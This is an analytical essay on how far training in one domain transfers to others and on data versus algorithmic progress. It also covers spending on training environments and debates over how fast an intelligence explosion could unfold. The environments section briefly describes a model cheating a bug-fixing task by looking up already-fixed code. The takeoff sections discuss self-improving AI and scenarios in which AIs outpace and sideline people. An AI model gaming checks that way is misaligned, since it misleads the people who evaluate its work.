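Robotics provides some of the most direct evidence that data from one setting can help in another. In 2023, Google DeepMind and many academic laboratories pooled recordings from 22 kinds of robot for the Open X-Embodiment project. They trained a large model on recordings from several robots, then tested whether it could make one robot perform skills that appeared only in another robot's recordings. The model succeeded about three times as often as an earlier one trained without the pooled data. When the researchers removed the recordings that contained those skills, much of the advantage disappeared.

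Skills did transfer between robots with different bodies and cameras, but those skills still had to be somewhere in the data, and the robots were mostly arms moving household objects. Learning surgery from recordings of warehouse work would require much broader transfer.

The best-known argument for broader transfer between domains comes from benchmark scores. The research organisation Epoch AI calculated how similarly different benchmarks rank the same models, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. So a model that does well at maths usually does well at tasks in other categories too.

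Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for the combination of benchmarks that accounts for the most variation between models. One combination, in which every benchmark counts positively, accounted for about half of it. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied the same method to 39 models and 14 benchmarks, treating each model like a person taking a set of intelligence tests. Psychologists call the resulting common factor g, and use it to describe how people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others.

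But correlated scores don't prove that skill in one domain improves skill in another. Suppose a company trains its models separately on law and chemistry, and training in one doesn't help in the other. Its 2023 model scores 20 per cent in law and 30 in chemistry, its 2024 model 50 and 55, and its 2025 model 80 and 85. The models rank in the same order in both subjects, even though there was no transfer. Real laboratories also train on many domains at once, and Epoch AI warns that differences in release date and computing power raise the correlations it reports.

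Epoch AI calls the two explanations "deep", where one underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, and "contingent", where the abilities are separate and developers pay to improve each one. Both would produce much the same scores. Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent explanation in a second, weaker pattern, which it named "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models showed it most strongly. These models were unusually good at agent tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced maths. If one ability governed everything, Anthropic's focus on coding agents should have made its models exceptional at maths too.

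Trends over time also show broad progress with large differences between domains. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, judged by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended this measure beyond software. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, horizons in other domains also grew exponentially but differed in length. Preliminary results in 2025 put the horizon for operating a computer through its screen at about a hundredth of those for software, science questions and maths contests.

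If time horizons in two domains grow at the same rate, the weaker domain trails the stronger by a constant delay. With a horizon a hundred times shorter, it would take a little over two years to reach the stronger domain's current level if horizons double every four months, and nearly four years if they double every seven. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. The shared growth could come from transfer between domains, but also from larger budgets and more training data in every domain.

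### Separating transfer from coverage

The experiments that found little transfer are limited too, because they used small open models and usually trained them on one domain at a time. Lu, Zhao and colleagues, in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, trained models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on problems about cause and effect. Reinforcement learning generalised better than imitation only for some combinations of model size and type of problem, and it worked well only when the model was already fairly competent. A frontier model is far more competent than any of these before the training starts, so its training might transfer much more. But Hu and colleagues compared larger and smaller versions of the same models and found that the gains from size were larger in the trained domains than in the others.

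A better experiment would keep the amount of training fixed and vary only its breadth. A developer could give copies of one strong model the same total amount of reinforcement learning, spread over 1, 4, 16 or 64 existing domains, and train another copy only to follow instructions and answer in the right form. All the copies would then study an invented subject as large as a university course, with its own rules and vocabulary, so that no model could have read about it before. The developer would record how many examples each copy needed to reach the same score.

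If the copy trained only to follow instructions needed 10,000 examples and the copy trained on 64 domains needed 1,000, broad training would have made the model ten times as sample-efficient in a new field. If both needed 10,000, it would seem much more likely that today's models are broadly competent because their training covered so many domains. Repeating the experiment with models of several sizes would show whether the result depends on model size.

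Outsiders can do a cheaper version by testing finished models on an unusual benchmark and checking whether the scores follow the common factor. Epoch AI suggests this but points out that outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell which tasks would be unusual for those models.

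## Where language models get their domain knowledge

Domain knowledge appears to enter a language model at almost every stage, from the choice of web pages to the instructions a user types. Outsiders rarely know exactly what a company trained its leading model on, so the evidence here comes from papers that some laboratories have published about their methods, and from what people who sell them training material have told reporters and researchers.

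### From web pages to practice tasks

Pretraining starts with text from the web, and developers choose which text to use. In a 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models, Meta reported a mix of roughly 50 per cent general knowledge, 25 per cent mathematics and reasoning, 17 per cent code and 8 per cent text in many languages. These proportions differ from the web's because Meta built separate tools to find pages of code and mathematics, and cut back on subjects that the web covers heavily, such as arts and entertainment. Removing spam and duplicate pages would help a model in almost any field, but raising the share of mathematics and reasoning to a quarter favours particular domains.

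After pretraining comes mid-training, when the model still learns by predicting text, but from a smaller and more carefully chosen collection. Meta tested how much this could help by adding practice problems from two mathematics benchmarks near the end of pretraining. The score of a model with 8 billion parameters rose by 24 per cent on new problems from the easier benchmark and by 6.4 per cent on the harder one. A model with 405 billion parameters hardly improved, and Meta concluded that the larger model didn't need examples from the domain to do well. Size can therefore make up for missing domain-specific data, at least for school mathematics, which had already appeared many times in the larger model's pretraining data.

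Developers then pay people to write examples of good answers. For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage. It then trained the model on people's rankings of its answers. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's answers to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Most of this training taught the model to do what the user asked, which is useful in every domain.

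Later examples have been much more specialised. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who wrote that companies spend billions of dollars on questions and worked answers from doctors, scientists and other experts. Millidge compared this to expert systems, an older kind of AI in which programmers wrote down specialists' knowledge as rules. Specialists now supply examples instead, which the network learns to imitate.

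Models also practise in training environments. For Epoch AI's *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and the start-ups that supply them. One environment they describe imitates the Bloomberg terminal, which bankers use to look up financial data. The model has to find the five-year growth rates of several companies, and a program checks its figures. Other environments imitate Excel, Airbnb or a software project with a bug.

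The model learns from these tasks by comparing successful attempts with failed ones, so it learns nothing from a task that it always passes or always fails. Several interviewees wanted it to succeed at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time at first. The task must also be hard to cheat at. For example, a model that is supposed to fix a bug might look up a later version of the code that already contains the fix. For work judged by taste, such as a slide presentation, the seller may hire management consultants and designers to write the marking scheme, according to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*.

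Laboratories seldom publish how many environments they use, but DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, did so in its December 2025 paper on DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 environments and trained the model on about 85,000 tasks in total, most of them in web search and programming. An AI agent built these environments, so their number is a poor measure of how much human expertise went into them.

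Users can add domain knowledge after training by giving a model instructions, documents and tools. In *System-One RSI*, Fu, Jin and colleagues (2026) combined instructions with a little practice in commercial video games, which their system could not copy or restart. AI agents wrote control rules and labelled recordings of a few attempts, and a faster model learned from the labels. In one fight in *Black Myth: Wukong*, the character's average survival time rose from 24 to 260 seconds. This took far less experience than reinforcement learning usually needs, but the agents had to prepare rules and labels for each new game.

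### What companies pay

Barber and Denain's interviewees gave similar prices for tasks but very different prices for environments. The first four figures below come from their article. The last is what the data company Micro1 pays, according to Inc. Russia, citing a *Business Insider* story.

| Item | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| One practice task | $200 to $2,000 |
| Computation to train a model on one task | $2,400 |
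| Copy of a simple website | $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a complex program such as Slack | $300,000 |
| Internal records of a medium-sized company | $100,000 to $2 million |

Micro1 plans to spend $1 billion in a year on records such as office messages, documents and customer databases. It turns some of them into simulated workplaces for training models.

The suppliers have grown quickly. Scale AI, once among the largest, had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024, according to SemiAnalysis. By 2026, annualised revenue before paying contractors had reached $2 billion at Mercor, over $1 billion at Handshake and $500 million at Micro1, up from $100 million eight months earlier, according to TechCrunch figures cited by Inc. Russia. Investors are also funding smaller specialists such as Bespoke Labs, which builds environments for training and testing agents (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises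 $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

Nobody has published a reliable total for environments alone. Scale AI said in February 2026 that nearly half of its new training-data projects involved them, according to Inc. Russia. ChinaTalk estimated American data companies' sales to Chinese laboratories at about half a billion dollars, but that figure covers data labelling of all kinds, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026).

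The most direct figure is from September 2025, when The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* put the company's spending on computation for training, research and internal use at $5.9 billion or more in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic did spend $1 billion on environments over a year, that would be a large expense, but only about 8 per cent of its spending on this computation at that rate.

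Environments matter despite their low price, because good tasks make the computation more useful. If a laboratory saves $1,000 by buying a task with a faulty marking scheme, it may waste $2,400 of computation on it. The tasks worth practising also change as models improve. Halluminate estimates that the complexity of environments for financial work has to double every six to eight months to keep challenging the best models, though it sells such environments and so has a commercial interest in this claim.

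### Comparing better data with better models

Spending figures show that companies value data, but not how much of AI's progress came from it. In September 2026, Patel and J. Han tried to measure this for pretraining in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, an experiment published by the Dwarkesh Podcast.

The researchers chose one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. A recipe specifies the network's design and how it learns, including the rule that turns errors into adjustments. The first recipe was GPT-2's, and the last was from OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The first collection, OpenWebText, contained about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The last, UltraFineWeb, is far larger, and its makers built it by filtering a scrape of the whole web with much more sophisticated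 methods.

Patel and Han trained one model for each of the 49 combinations, using 3.16 × 10¹⁸ operations. They also trained models at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations, at least three times each, to see how performance grew with computation. At every budget they looked for the best balance between the number of parameters and the amount of text. They scored the models on OLMES, ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions.

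They calculated compute efficiency gains from the scores. The gain is the factor by which a better method or dataset cuts the computation needed for the same performance. If an old combination needs 10¹⁹ operations to reach a score and a new one needs 10¹⁸, the gain is 10.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| New recipe, old data | 1.24 times | 3.7 times |
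| New data, old recipe | 1.51 times | 12.0 times |
| New recipe and new data | 1.57 times | about 15 times |
| Product of the two separate gains | 1.87 times | about 44 times |

Data provided about 3.6 doublings and recipes about 1.9, so data accounted for roughly two-thirds of the improvement measured in doublings. Expressed as a multiplier, the gain from data was over three times as large as the gain from recipes.

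Patel and Han concluded that improvements in recipe and in data were mostly independent. For their grid of 49 models, they assumed that each recipe and each dataset adds a fixed number of points to the score, whichever of the other it is paired with. This accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in scores. The rest came from interactions between recipe and data, and from noise.

But the table suggests that the two gains overlap considerably when measured in computation. Once a model had the 2025 data, changing to the 2025 recipe reduced the computation needed by a further factor of only about 1.25 (15 divided by 12), instead of 3.7. This may be because the newer recipes help less at smaller budgets. With the new data, a model needs only about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations to match the old combination at 10¹⁹, so the new recipe is applied at a much smaller scale. The 88 per cent figure might not reflect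 this effect because it describes scores at a single budget.

The experiment was also tiny by current standards. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 30,000 times as much computation. Many of the improvements to models since 2019 were meant to keep large training runs stable or to reduce the computation needed to process long documents, so a small experiment captures little of their benefit. Patel and Han think the main contribution of model research may have been to make larger amounts of computation usable at all. They add that their error bars probably understate the uncertainty about the recipes, because they could tune only some of the training settings.

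Better data might also matter less to a large model. A small model has little capacity, so poor text displaces more useful text. A large one can absorb a lot of mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. Very strict filtering might also leave so little text that a large model would have to be trained on the same pages dozens of times. Patel and Han didn't test synthetic data, experts' examples or reinforcement learning, which they think produced many of the gains of the past two years.

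### Why text prediction and benchmarks can disagree

A reader objected that Patel and Han should have compared the models by how well they predicted text, which is the usual measure of pretraining. That comparison could have changed the result, because better data can raise a model's benchmark score without improving its predictions on a fixed collection of text.

Suppose a developer replaces half of the web pages in a model's training data with textbooks, and the share of exam questions the model answers correctly rises from 40 to 55 per cent. Its loss on ordinary web pages might get slightly worse, rising from 3.0 to 3.1, because it has read fewer discussions of football and celebrities. Its loss on textbooks would improve a lot. A better optimiser, by contrast, would probably improve all three results.

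A study that measures loss on one fixed collection is therefore good for comparing recipes but bad for comparing datasets. Benchmarks can compare both, but training on data that merely resembles the questions also raises scores. Epoch AI thinks this should make us only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models generalise to some extent.

Patel and Han's results include an example of this disagreement. At their largest budget, a model trained with a recipe called NeoX scored lower on the benchmarks than one trained with GPT-2's recipe, but it was better at predicting educational text that neither model had trained on. Patel and Han suspect that noise in the benchmark scores caused the disagreement.

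### How much progress came from algorithms

Millidge had argued before the experiment that most of what is called algorithmic progress is progress in data. According to Epoch AI's summary of his case, developers have spent a great deal of money and effort replacing raw web pages with heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about.

Epoch AI finds the point about synthetic data the most convincing, because a small model can learn from a larger model's output with very little computation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the performance of the model it learned from, with about 3 per cent of the training computation. But someone first had to train the larger model, so this saving in computation isn't evidence of a more efficient way to learn from scratch.

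A different explanation for fast measured progress is that a few algorithms become more valuable as computation grows. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested individual improvements on small networks and found that most raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements raised it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 expected from multiplying their separate gains. Patel and Han later found a similar shortfall.

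Most of the gap between 7.9 and 22,000 closed when Gundlach and colleagues allowed for scale. They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time. To reach a fairly poor loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer, and to reach a better loss it needed 29 times as much. They extended these trends to about 10²² operations, the budget that the long-run trend among notable models gives for 2023, and estimated the following gains:

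- The change from LSTMs to early transformers saved a factor of 352.
- A better balance between parameters and text, which DeepMind published in 2022, saved a factor of 3.7.
- Everything else saved a factor of about 2.6.

The total is about 3,360, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Measured in doublings, the first two changes account for 88 per cent of the total. Patel and Han's grid gives the same percentage, but this is a coincidence.

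Much of this gain required no new ideas after 2017. A company that adopted transformers then and only bought more chips afterwards would have moved further ahead of LSTMs every year. Gundlach and colleagues show that estimates of progress therefore depend on the baseline. A series of growing transformers with one later improvement gains about 63 per cent a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs, but relative to ordinary transformers it stays twice as efficient throughout.

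These numbers depend on a very long extrapolation. The experiments used networks with fewer than 30 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the trends have to hold over about five more orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also didn't compare datasets. They estimated from the literature that better data gives a gain of up to about 3 times, but considered this highly uncertain.

The two studies are compatible. Patel and Han's oldest recipe was already a transformer, so their experiment leaves out the largest improvement that Gundlach and colleagues found. Both studies found that later changes to the recipe saved less than a factor of ten at small scale. Epoch AI thinks that data and scale both matter, but notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

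Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, divides the subject into five parts:

- Apart from the transformer itself, better learning algorithms have probably saved less than a factor of ten since 2018.
- Other inventions let models handle much longer texts, which is important but hard to express as a saving.
- Engineers also fit the software to particular chips, but this has a ceiling, since no program can use more than 100 per cent of a chip.
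- Better data, including experts' work and the output of larger models, has improved the best models by an unknown amount.
- Some changes, such as step-by-step reasoning and training on human feedback, gave models new abilities instead of making the old ones cheaper.

Byrnes checked this against nanochat, a small language model that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, so the cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years. Byrnes suggested that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, learning algorithms 5, fitting the software to the chips 2.5, and data 8, which multiply to 600.

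He chose these numbers to fit the total, and says he has no experience of training language models. Still, his guesses of 8 for data and 5 for algorithms are fairly close to the factors of 12.0 and 3.7 that Patel and Han measured seven months later. Both comparisons start from GPT-2 and use small models, so neither shows what the split would be in a frontier model.

### Better filtering is not always domain knowledge

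Even if data produced two-thirds of the gain in Patel and Han's experiment, domain-specific structure may not have. Most of their datasets were selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The people who made these datasets improved the way software extracts text from web pages, removed duplicates and looked for pages worth reading, but didn't write anything new about chemistry or law. Their methods are mostly general, much like a better optimiser.

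The Pile, one of the datasets in the experiment, was designed to include medical papers, computer code, patents, legal opinions and parliamentary debates. It did much worse than OpenWebText, although it was larger and more varied. Patel and Han suspect that much of this specialised text did little to help with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The Pile might have done much better than OpenWebText on a test about patents. So their experiment probably measures the value of general data engineering more than the value of domain knowledge.

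It can be hard to tell whether a data filter is a general improvement or domain-specific structure. Some filters use a classifier that predicts which pages will improve a model's performance, and someone has to choose the tests that define performance. If the tests resemble school exams, the filter will favour text that resembles school lessons. We could find out how general such a filter is by training a model on the filtered text and testing it on subjects the filter's makers had not considered. We could count the filter as a general improvement if it helped as much with shipping law and beekeeping as with school science, but it would be closer to domain-specific structure if it helped only with school science.

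Experts' examples and simulated offices are much clearer cases of domain-specific structure, but no public experiment has measured how much of a frontier model's ability depends on them. Epoch AI found too little public data on the computation used in post-training to estimate a trend. A laboratory could measure how much a model's ability depends on these sources by repeating its post-training without, say, all the financial environments, and then testing the model on financial work.

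### Would a good learner need all this practice?

In his December 2025 essay, Patel argued that the trade in environments is a reason to doubt that human-like AI is close. People don't need to practice with every program they might use before they start work. If models will soon learn on the job too, there is little point in teaching them to use Excel or a web browser in advance, and if they won't, they are not about to replace most workers.

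Patel illustrated this with a dinner conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had to decide from slides whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that this was a standard image-classification problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel thought the reply missed the point, because the next laboratory prepares its slides differently and the biologist's next task is something else. If a job includes a hundred such small tasks, and data and training for each cost $20,000, automating that one job would cost $2 million, and much of the work would be useless to other employers.

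One reply is that companies may buy environments as a cheap stopgap until better learners arrive. Suppose that a $300,000 copy of Slack would help a company earn an extra $1 million over the next year. The company should buy it even if a better learner will make it worthless the year after. Even if a model could learn on the job, training it once and copying it might be cheaper than teaching it separately for each customer. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks people underestimate how much of a job depends on skills and context specific to one company. The reply weakens his inference from what companies buy to what they expect, but not his observation that present models need the practice.

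Practice could also teach skills that are useful far beyond the environment where the model learns them. Barber and Denain quote Karpathy's view that models trained on many kinds of checkable task "spontaneously develop strategies that look like 'reasoning' to humans". Their interviewees wanted tasks that draw on common skills for the same reason. The published experiments on small models give this idea limited support, since they found little transfer between environments on average. One seller of environments also told Barber and Denain that maths tasks don't transfer as well as other kinds.

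The most ambitious reply is that companies need to train a model well only in AI research, because it could then invent the better learner itself. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that has occupied researchers for most of a century. He adds that a company with this plan wouldn't need to teach its model to make PowerPoint slides.

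The second objection is weak, because a company with customers would teach those skills regardless of what it expected from its research. The first is stronger but not conclusive. Engineers design aircraft that can do things no engineer can, so a system might be able to invent an ability that it lacks. However, research involves learning from months of failed experiments, and a system that does this badly may be a poor researcher. The plan also depends on domain-specific structure at the start. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI aims to have autonomous AI researchers by March 2028, and expects this to require a lot of data and carefully designed tasks.

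All of these arguments change if models can prepare their own practice. DeepSeek's agent built environments automatically in 2025, and ChinaTalk suggests that a developer who waits long enough might as well have GPT-6 Astra make slide-making environments instead of buying them. If the cost of preparing a model for one small task fell from $20,000 to $20, a company could train it for all hundred tasks in Patel's imaginary job for $2,000. The model would still learn less efficiently than a person, but at that price the company might not care. The saving would probably be smallest for tasks like the biologist's, where someone who knows the slides still has to identify the macrophages.

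## Arguments about what the gap does to the speed of an intelligence explosion

An AI that could prepare its own practice with few resources would enter new fields much faster than today's models do. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated where such speed would lead before modern language models existed. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) points out that Hanson's own equations for an economy of software copies of human brains give a doubling time of months, compared with about two decades for the world economy today. They disagreed about whether a single AI could get far ahead of everyone else within weeks or hours. In the slow case in this debate, one system's lead grows slowly, but the economy as a whole can still grow very fast.

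### Hanson's case for a shared takeoff

Hanson's argument has four premises:

1. Competence consists of many separate abilities, so one improvement helps with only a few of them.
2. Each ability depends on content of its own, such as facts, habits, designs and small tricks.
3. People and firms all over the world gather that content gradually, in the course of their work.
4. An innovator can't stop others from copying its ideas, and has to trade for whatever it lacks.

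If all four are true, no single system gets far ahead of the rest of the world quickly.

According to Open Philanthropy's notes, he holds the premise about separate abilities mainly because he thinks the brain consists of many modules with different structures. He thinks one mental task may use several of them, so improving a single module does little for the whole. He expects AI to develop like other complicated systems, such as ecosystems and large programs, which usually improve through many small changes. For example, Google's advances in software gave it a big advantage in its industry, but the gain was small compared with the world economy.

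Hanson also looked for a historical test. In a 2008 post from the Hanson and Yudkowsky collection, he imagined a company called UberTool with a set of tools that can improve one another. It improves them in secret, over many rounds, until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to this plan. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools hadn't made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that a few more insights would have changed this, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

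Hanson listed what determines how far the best competitor in a contest gets ahead of the others. A lead grows if earlier wins make later ones easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks if competitors need one another's products, share standards, or can find out what the others are doing. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every rival form on Earth, but farming and industry produced much less one-sided results. Hanson attributed this difference mainly to information having started to leak more easily.

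Yudkowsky accepted every item on the list and suggested several more. One was how quickly a competitor can use its output in its next attempt, which he thought helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. An AI that improves its own learning method has a better mind for its next attempt, but inventing the mouse did not improve Engelbart's brain.

### Intelligence as a set of tools

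The writer Magnus Vinding makes a version of the slow case that relies less on economics. The AI researcher Kaj Sotala quotes it at length and answers it in *Disjunctive AI scenarios*. Vinding starts from a common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and argues that this ability depends on tools in a very broad sense, including brain processes such as face recognition, parts of the body, physical devices, inherited ideas, and the services of other people. For example, almost anyone can order a laptop that nobody could make alone. He concludes that an AI as clever as one person would still be weak, and that the easiest way for it to use society's tools would be to trade for them.

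Vinding compares a tribe of thirty humans with a tribe of thirty chimpanzees. Without the knowledge of earlier generations, he argues, the humans would be about as powerless as the chimpanzees. Humans have a greater capacity to accumulate information, mostly through language, but it takes millions of people to turn that capacity into mathematics or aircraft. He adds that nobody has written down most of the knowledge that keeps an economy running. Workers on an oil rig, for example, know how to turn the right knobs, and a newcomer can learn this only through trial and error.

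Sotala found the argument compelling, but less so after recent progress in AI. He argued that tacit knowledge is essentially pattern recognition, which machines are increasingly good at. DeepMind had used AI to improve the power efficiency of Google's data centres by 15 per cent, even though Google had already optimised them heavily. DeepMind also said it might ask for extra sensors where its system lacked information. Sotala expects other businesses to reorganise themselves in the same way. For example, workers' knowledge of where things are in a warehouse stops mattering once an algorithm arranges the stock.

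This is a good reason to think tacit knowledge won't protect human workers forever, but it doesn't show that the change will be quick. Sotala expects it to take decades, and cites a rule of thumb that a deep-learning system needs at least 10 million labelled examples to match people at a task. That rule is out of date for language models, which can learn some tasks from a few examples, but people would still need to install the sensors.

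A shared takeoff could also leave people behind. Sotala describes a scenario by J. Storrs Hall in which AIs at first trade with the rest of the economy because each does best by specializing. But suppose an AI thinks a thousand times as fast as a person and needs an hour's work done. The wait would feel like an hour if it hired another AI, and like six weeks if it hired a person. The AIs would soon deal mostly with one another. Hall imagined such a community growing from the equivalent of 30,000 people to 5 billion in ten years, doubling about every seven months. As a commenter on Sotala's post pointed out, manufacturing and transport would slow this growth, because faster thinking doesn't get factories built any sooner.

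### The case for a fast takeoff

People who expect a fast takeoff can accept that competence requires a lot of content. They think a compact learning method, once somebody finds it, would collect that content much faster than people do, just as human brains collected it faster than those of other apes. Yudkowsky argued in a 2011 debate with Hanson that humans had outcompeted species with millions of years' more experience, and that a species without the right mental architecture had no chance of competing.

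In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky asked what returns an AI would get from working to improve its own thinking, meaning how much further improvement the better thinking could produce. Returns might shrink so quickly that improvement slows to a halt, for instance because each equal step takes ten times as much computation as the one before. They might stay roughly level, as in the world economy, where each round of discoveries supports the next. Or each round of improvement might produce much more than went into it, making growth explosive.

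Yudkowsky's evidence against a fizzle comes from human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so later gains in intelligence don't seem to have been vastly harder than earlier ones. And people have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could use its discoveries to improve its hardware and software. Yudkowsky called the evolutionary comparison "incredibly oversimplified". The time natural selection took is also a poor guide to how hard the same steps would be for engineers.

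Vinding and Yudkowsky draw opposite conclusions from the same comparison between humans and other apes, and each is partly right. The ability to accumulate culture gave humans an advantage that no chimpanzee could copy. But people with roughly our brains lived as hunter-gatherers for most of the last 300,000 years, so a good learner without much accumulated knowledge can remain weak for a very long time. An AI would start in a much better position because it could read what people have already written, but that would not give it a head start on things nobody has written down.

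Byrnes's 2025 essay gives a more specific version of the fast case. He expects a new kind of learner, similar to the human cortex, to replace language models. Once it does anything impressive that language models can't, he expects it to need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to far exceed people at nearly everything. By his account, the *AI 2027* scenario puts the same step at millions of person-years. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train such a system to the level of an adult human, perhaps in a couple of weeks. He expects the whole change from seeming irrelevance to superhuman ability to take two years at most.

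Byrnes expects so little warning because he thinks language models get most of their power from imitating human text. A learner that didn't imitate would have to work out language and science more or less for itself. It would look worse than existing products until it had nearly succeeded, and whatever got it to the human level would soon take it further. He thinks it would still have gaps in its knowledge by then. If its training hadn't covered cryptocurrency, for example, it would spend a day reading about the subject and trying out the code, and would then understand it better than any expert. So he and Hanson disagree mainly about how long a good learner would take to acquire the knowledge specific to each field, and less about whether such knowledge exists.

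Byrnes presents these figures as guesses that depend heavily on his opinions about how the brain works. His critic replied that weaker versions of the new learner would come first. They might need 1,000 times as much computation as a brain, but companies already have huge data centres and could combine the new method with language models. In his view, somebody would then automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superhuman system on a gaming card. The critic expects the transition to take about six months to a few years, which is still fast by most standards.

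Byrnes answered that many parts of the brain are essential, and that a system might do nothing impressive until it had nearly all of them. He conceded that sudden breakthroughs of great commercial value are rare, but said that wheeled suitcases and the original Bitcoin could have been invented years earlier. These examples show that a simple idea can go unnoticed for a long time, but they are weak evidence about a general learning algorithm, which would probably need far more development than a wheeled suitcase did.

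### Does an AI need to master anything besides AI research?

A self-improving AI might have to master only one field, AI research. This research happens mostly on computers and produces numerical results, and a laboratory can set new problems without waiting for patients or harvests. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether AI progress could keep accelerating on a constant amount of hardware, as each generation of AI writes better software for the next. Sceptics expect the design and production of chips to limit this acceleration.

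Hanson's premise about separate abilities doesn't rule out such a loop, but the effect on other fields depends on what the loop produces. Suppose a hospital gets ten new results a day about a treatment, and an AI needs 10,000 of them to give good advice, so it has to wait 1,000 days. Cheaper training alone wouldn't shorten the wait, but a learner that needed a tenth as many results would cut it to 100 days. A loop confined to AI research would transform medicine quickly only if it improved sample efficiency, or if the AI could work out the answers from what people already know.

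Byrnes makes a similar point with restaurants. When he asks researchers who focus on language models how an AI would learn to run one, they tend to suggest collecting emails and files from successful owners or building a simulated restaurant. Human owners don't prepare this way. Collecting the data might be slow or expensive, and some of it might not exist.

AI research also depends on other fields for its measurements. A laboratory can't tell whether its new model gives better medical advice without a medical test, which people who know medicine have to write and check. A loop without such tests would improve whatever it could measure on its own, probably programming and mathematics first. It could still become very good at designing learning algorithms, since a laboratory can measure sample efficiency on its own computers.

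Byrnes thinks the question matters less than either side supposes. In his view, an AI that can do excellent AI research will have reached that level through a kind of competence that also works in every other field. The sharp takeoff he describes doesn't require AI to improve itself. Self-improvement would only shorten the last part of an already short period.

### A gap that could close suddenly

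Poor sample efficiency slows AI down for as long as it lasts, but it also means that a better learner could master many more fields using data that already exists. Suppose the amount of data available in different fields ranges from 100 examples to 100 million, with a sixth of the fields in each of the six factors of ten. A learner that needs a million examples can master a third of the fields. If a new algorithm cuts the requirement to 1,000, it can master five-sixths of them without anyone collecting more data.

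If the improvement arrived all at once, half of all fields would become learnable together. If it arrived in three tenfold steps, two years apart, each step would add only a sixth of all fields, and competitors would have time to copy it. The size of today's gap therefore limits how much a better learner could change, but we can't infer from it how fast the change would come.

Spare hardware would make a sudden jump larger. If Byrnes is right about how little computation a brain-like learner needs, the chips companies have bought for language models could run hundreds of millions of copies of it as soon as it existed. If his critic is right, the early versions would use most of those chips, and further progress would have to wait for more efficient algorithms or more hardware.

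Fields with fewer than 1,000 examples would remain unlearnable in either case, unless the learner could make up the difference with knowledge from other fields, as people often do. An experienced doctor can learn something from a single unusual patient because one case is enough to correct a detailed picture the doctor already has. A good learner might need separate data for many fields at first, then much less for each additional field.

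### Copies that pool what they learn

Patel expects an explosion to come from work outside the laboratory. People become more capable mainly through experience, and in his December 2025 essay he argued that continual learning, or lasting improvement on the job, will drive most of the progress once AI reaches human level. Copies of one model would do different jobs, and the developer would combine what they had learned into a central model, an idea Patel credits to Millidge. In a passage that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Patel adds that this might cause an explosion "even if there's no more algorithmic progress".

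Combining what many copies learn could give a model a very large advantage over a human workforce. If 10,000 copies each work for a year, the combined model gains 10,000 years of experience, equivalent to 250 forty-year human careers. Suppose a fault in a power station occurs once in every thousand years of work. An engineer would have about a 4 per cent chance of seeing it during a career, while the copies would together see it about ten times a year.

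But pooling can't speed up results that take years to appear, such as the long-term effects of a drug. Much of the pooled experience would also be repetitive, and some customers would refuse to let a developer use what a copy had learned about their business.

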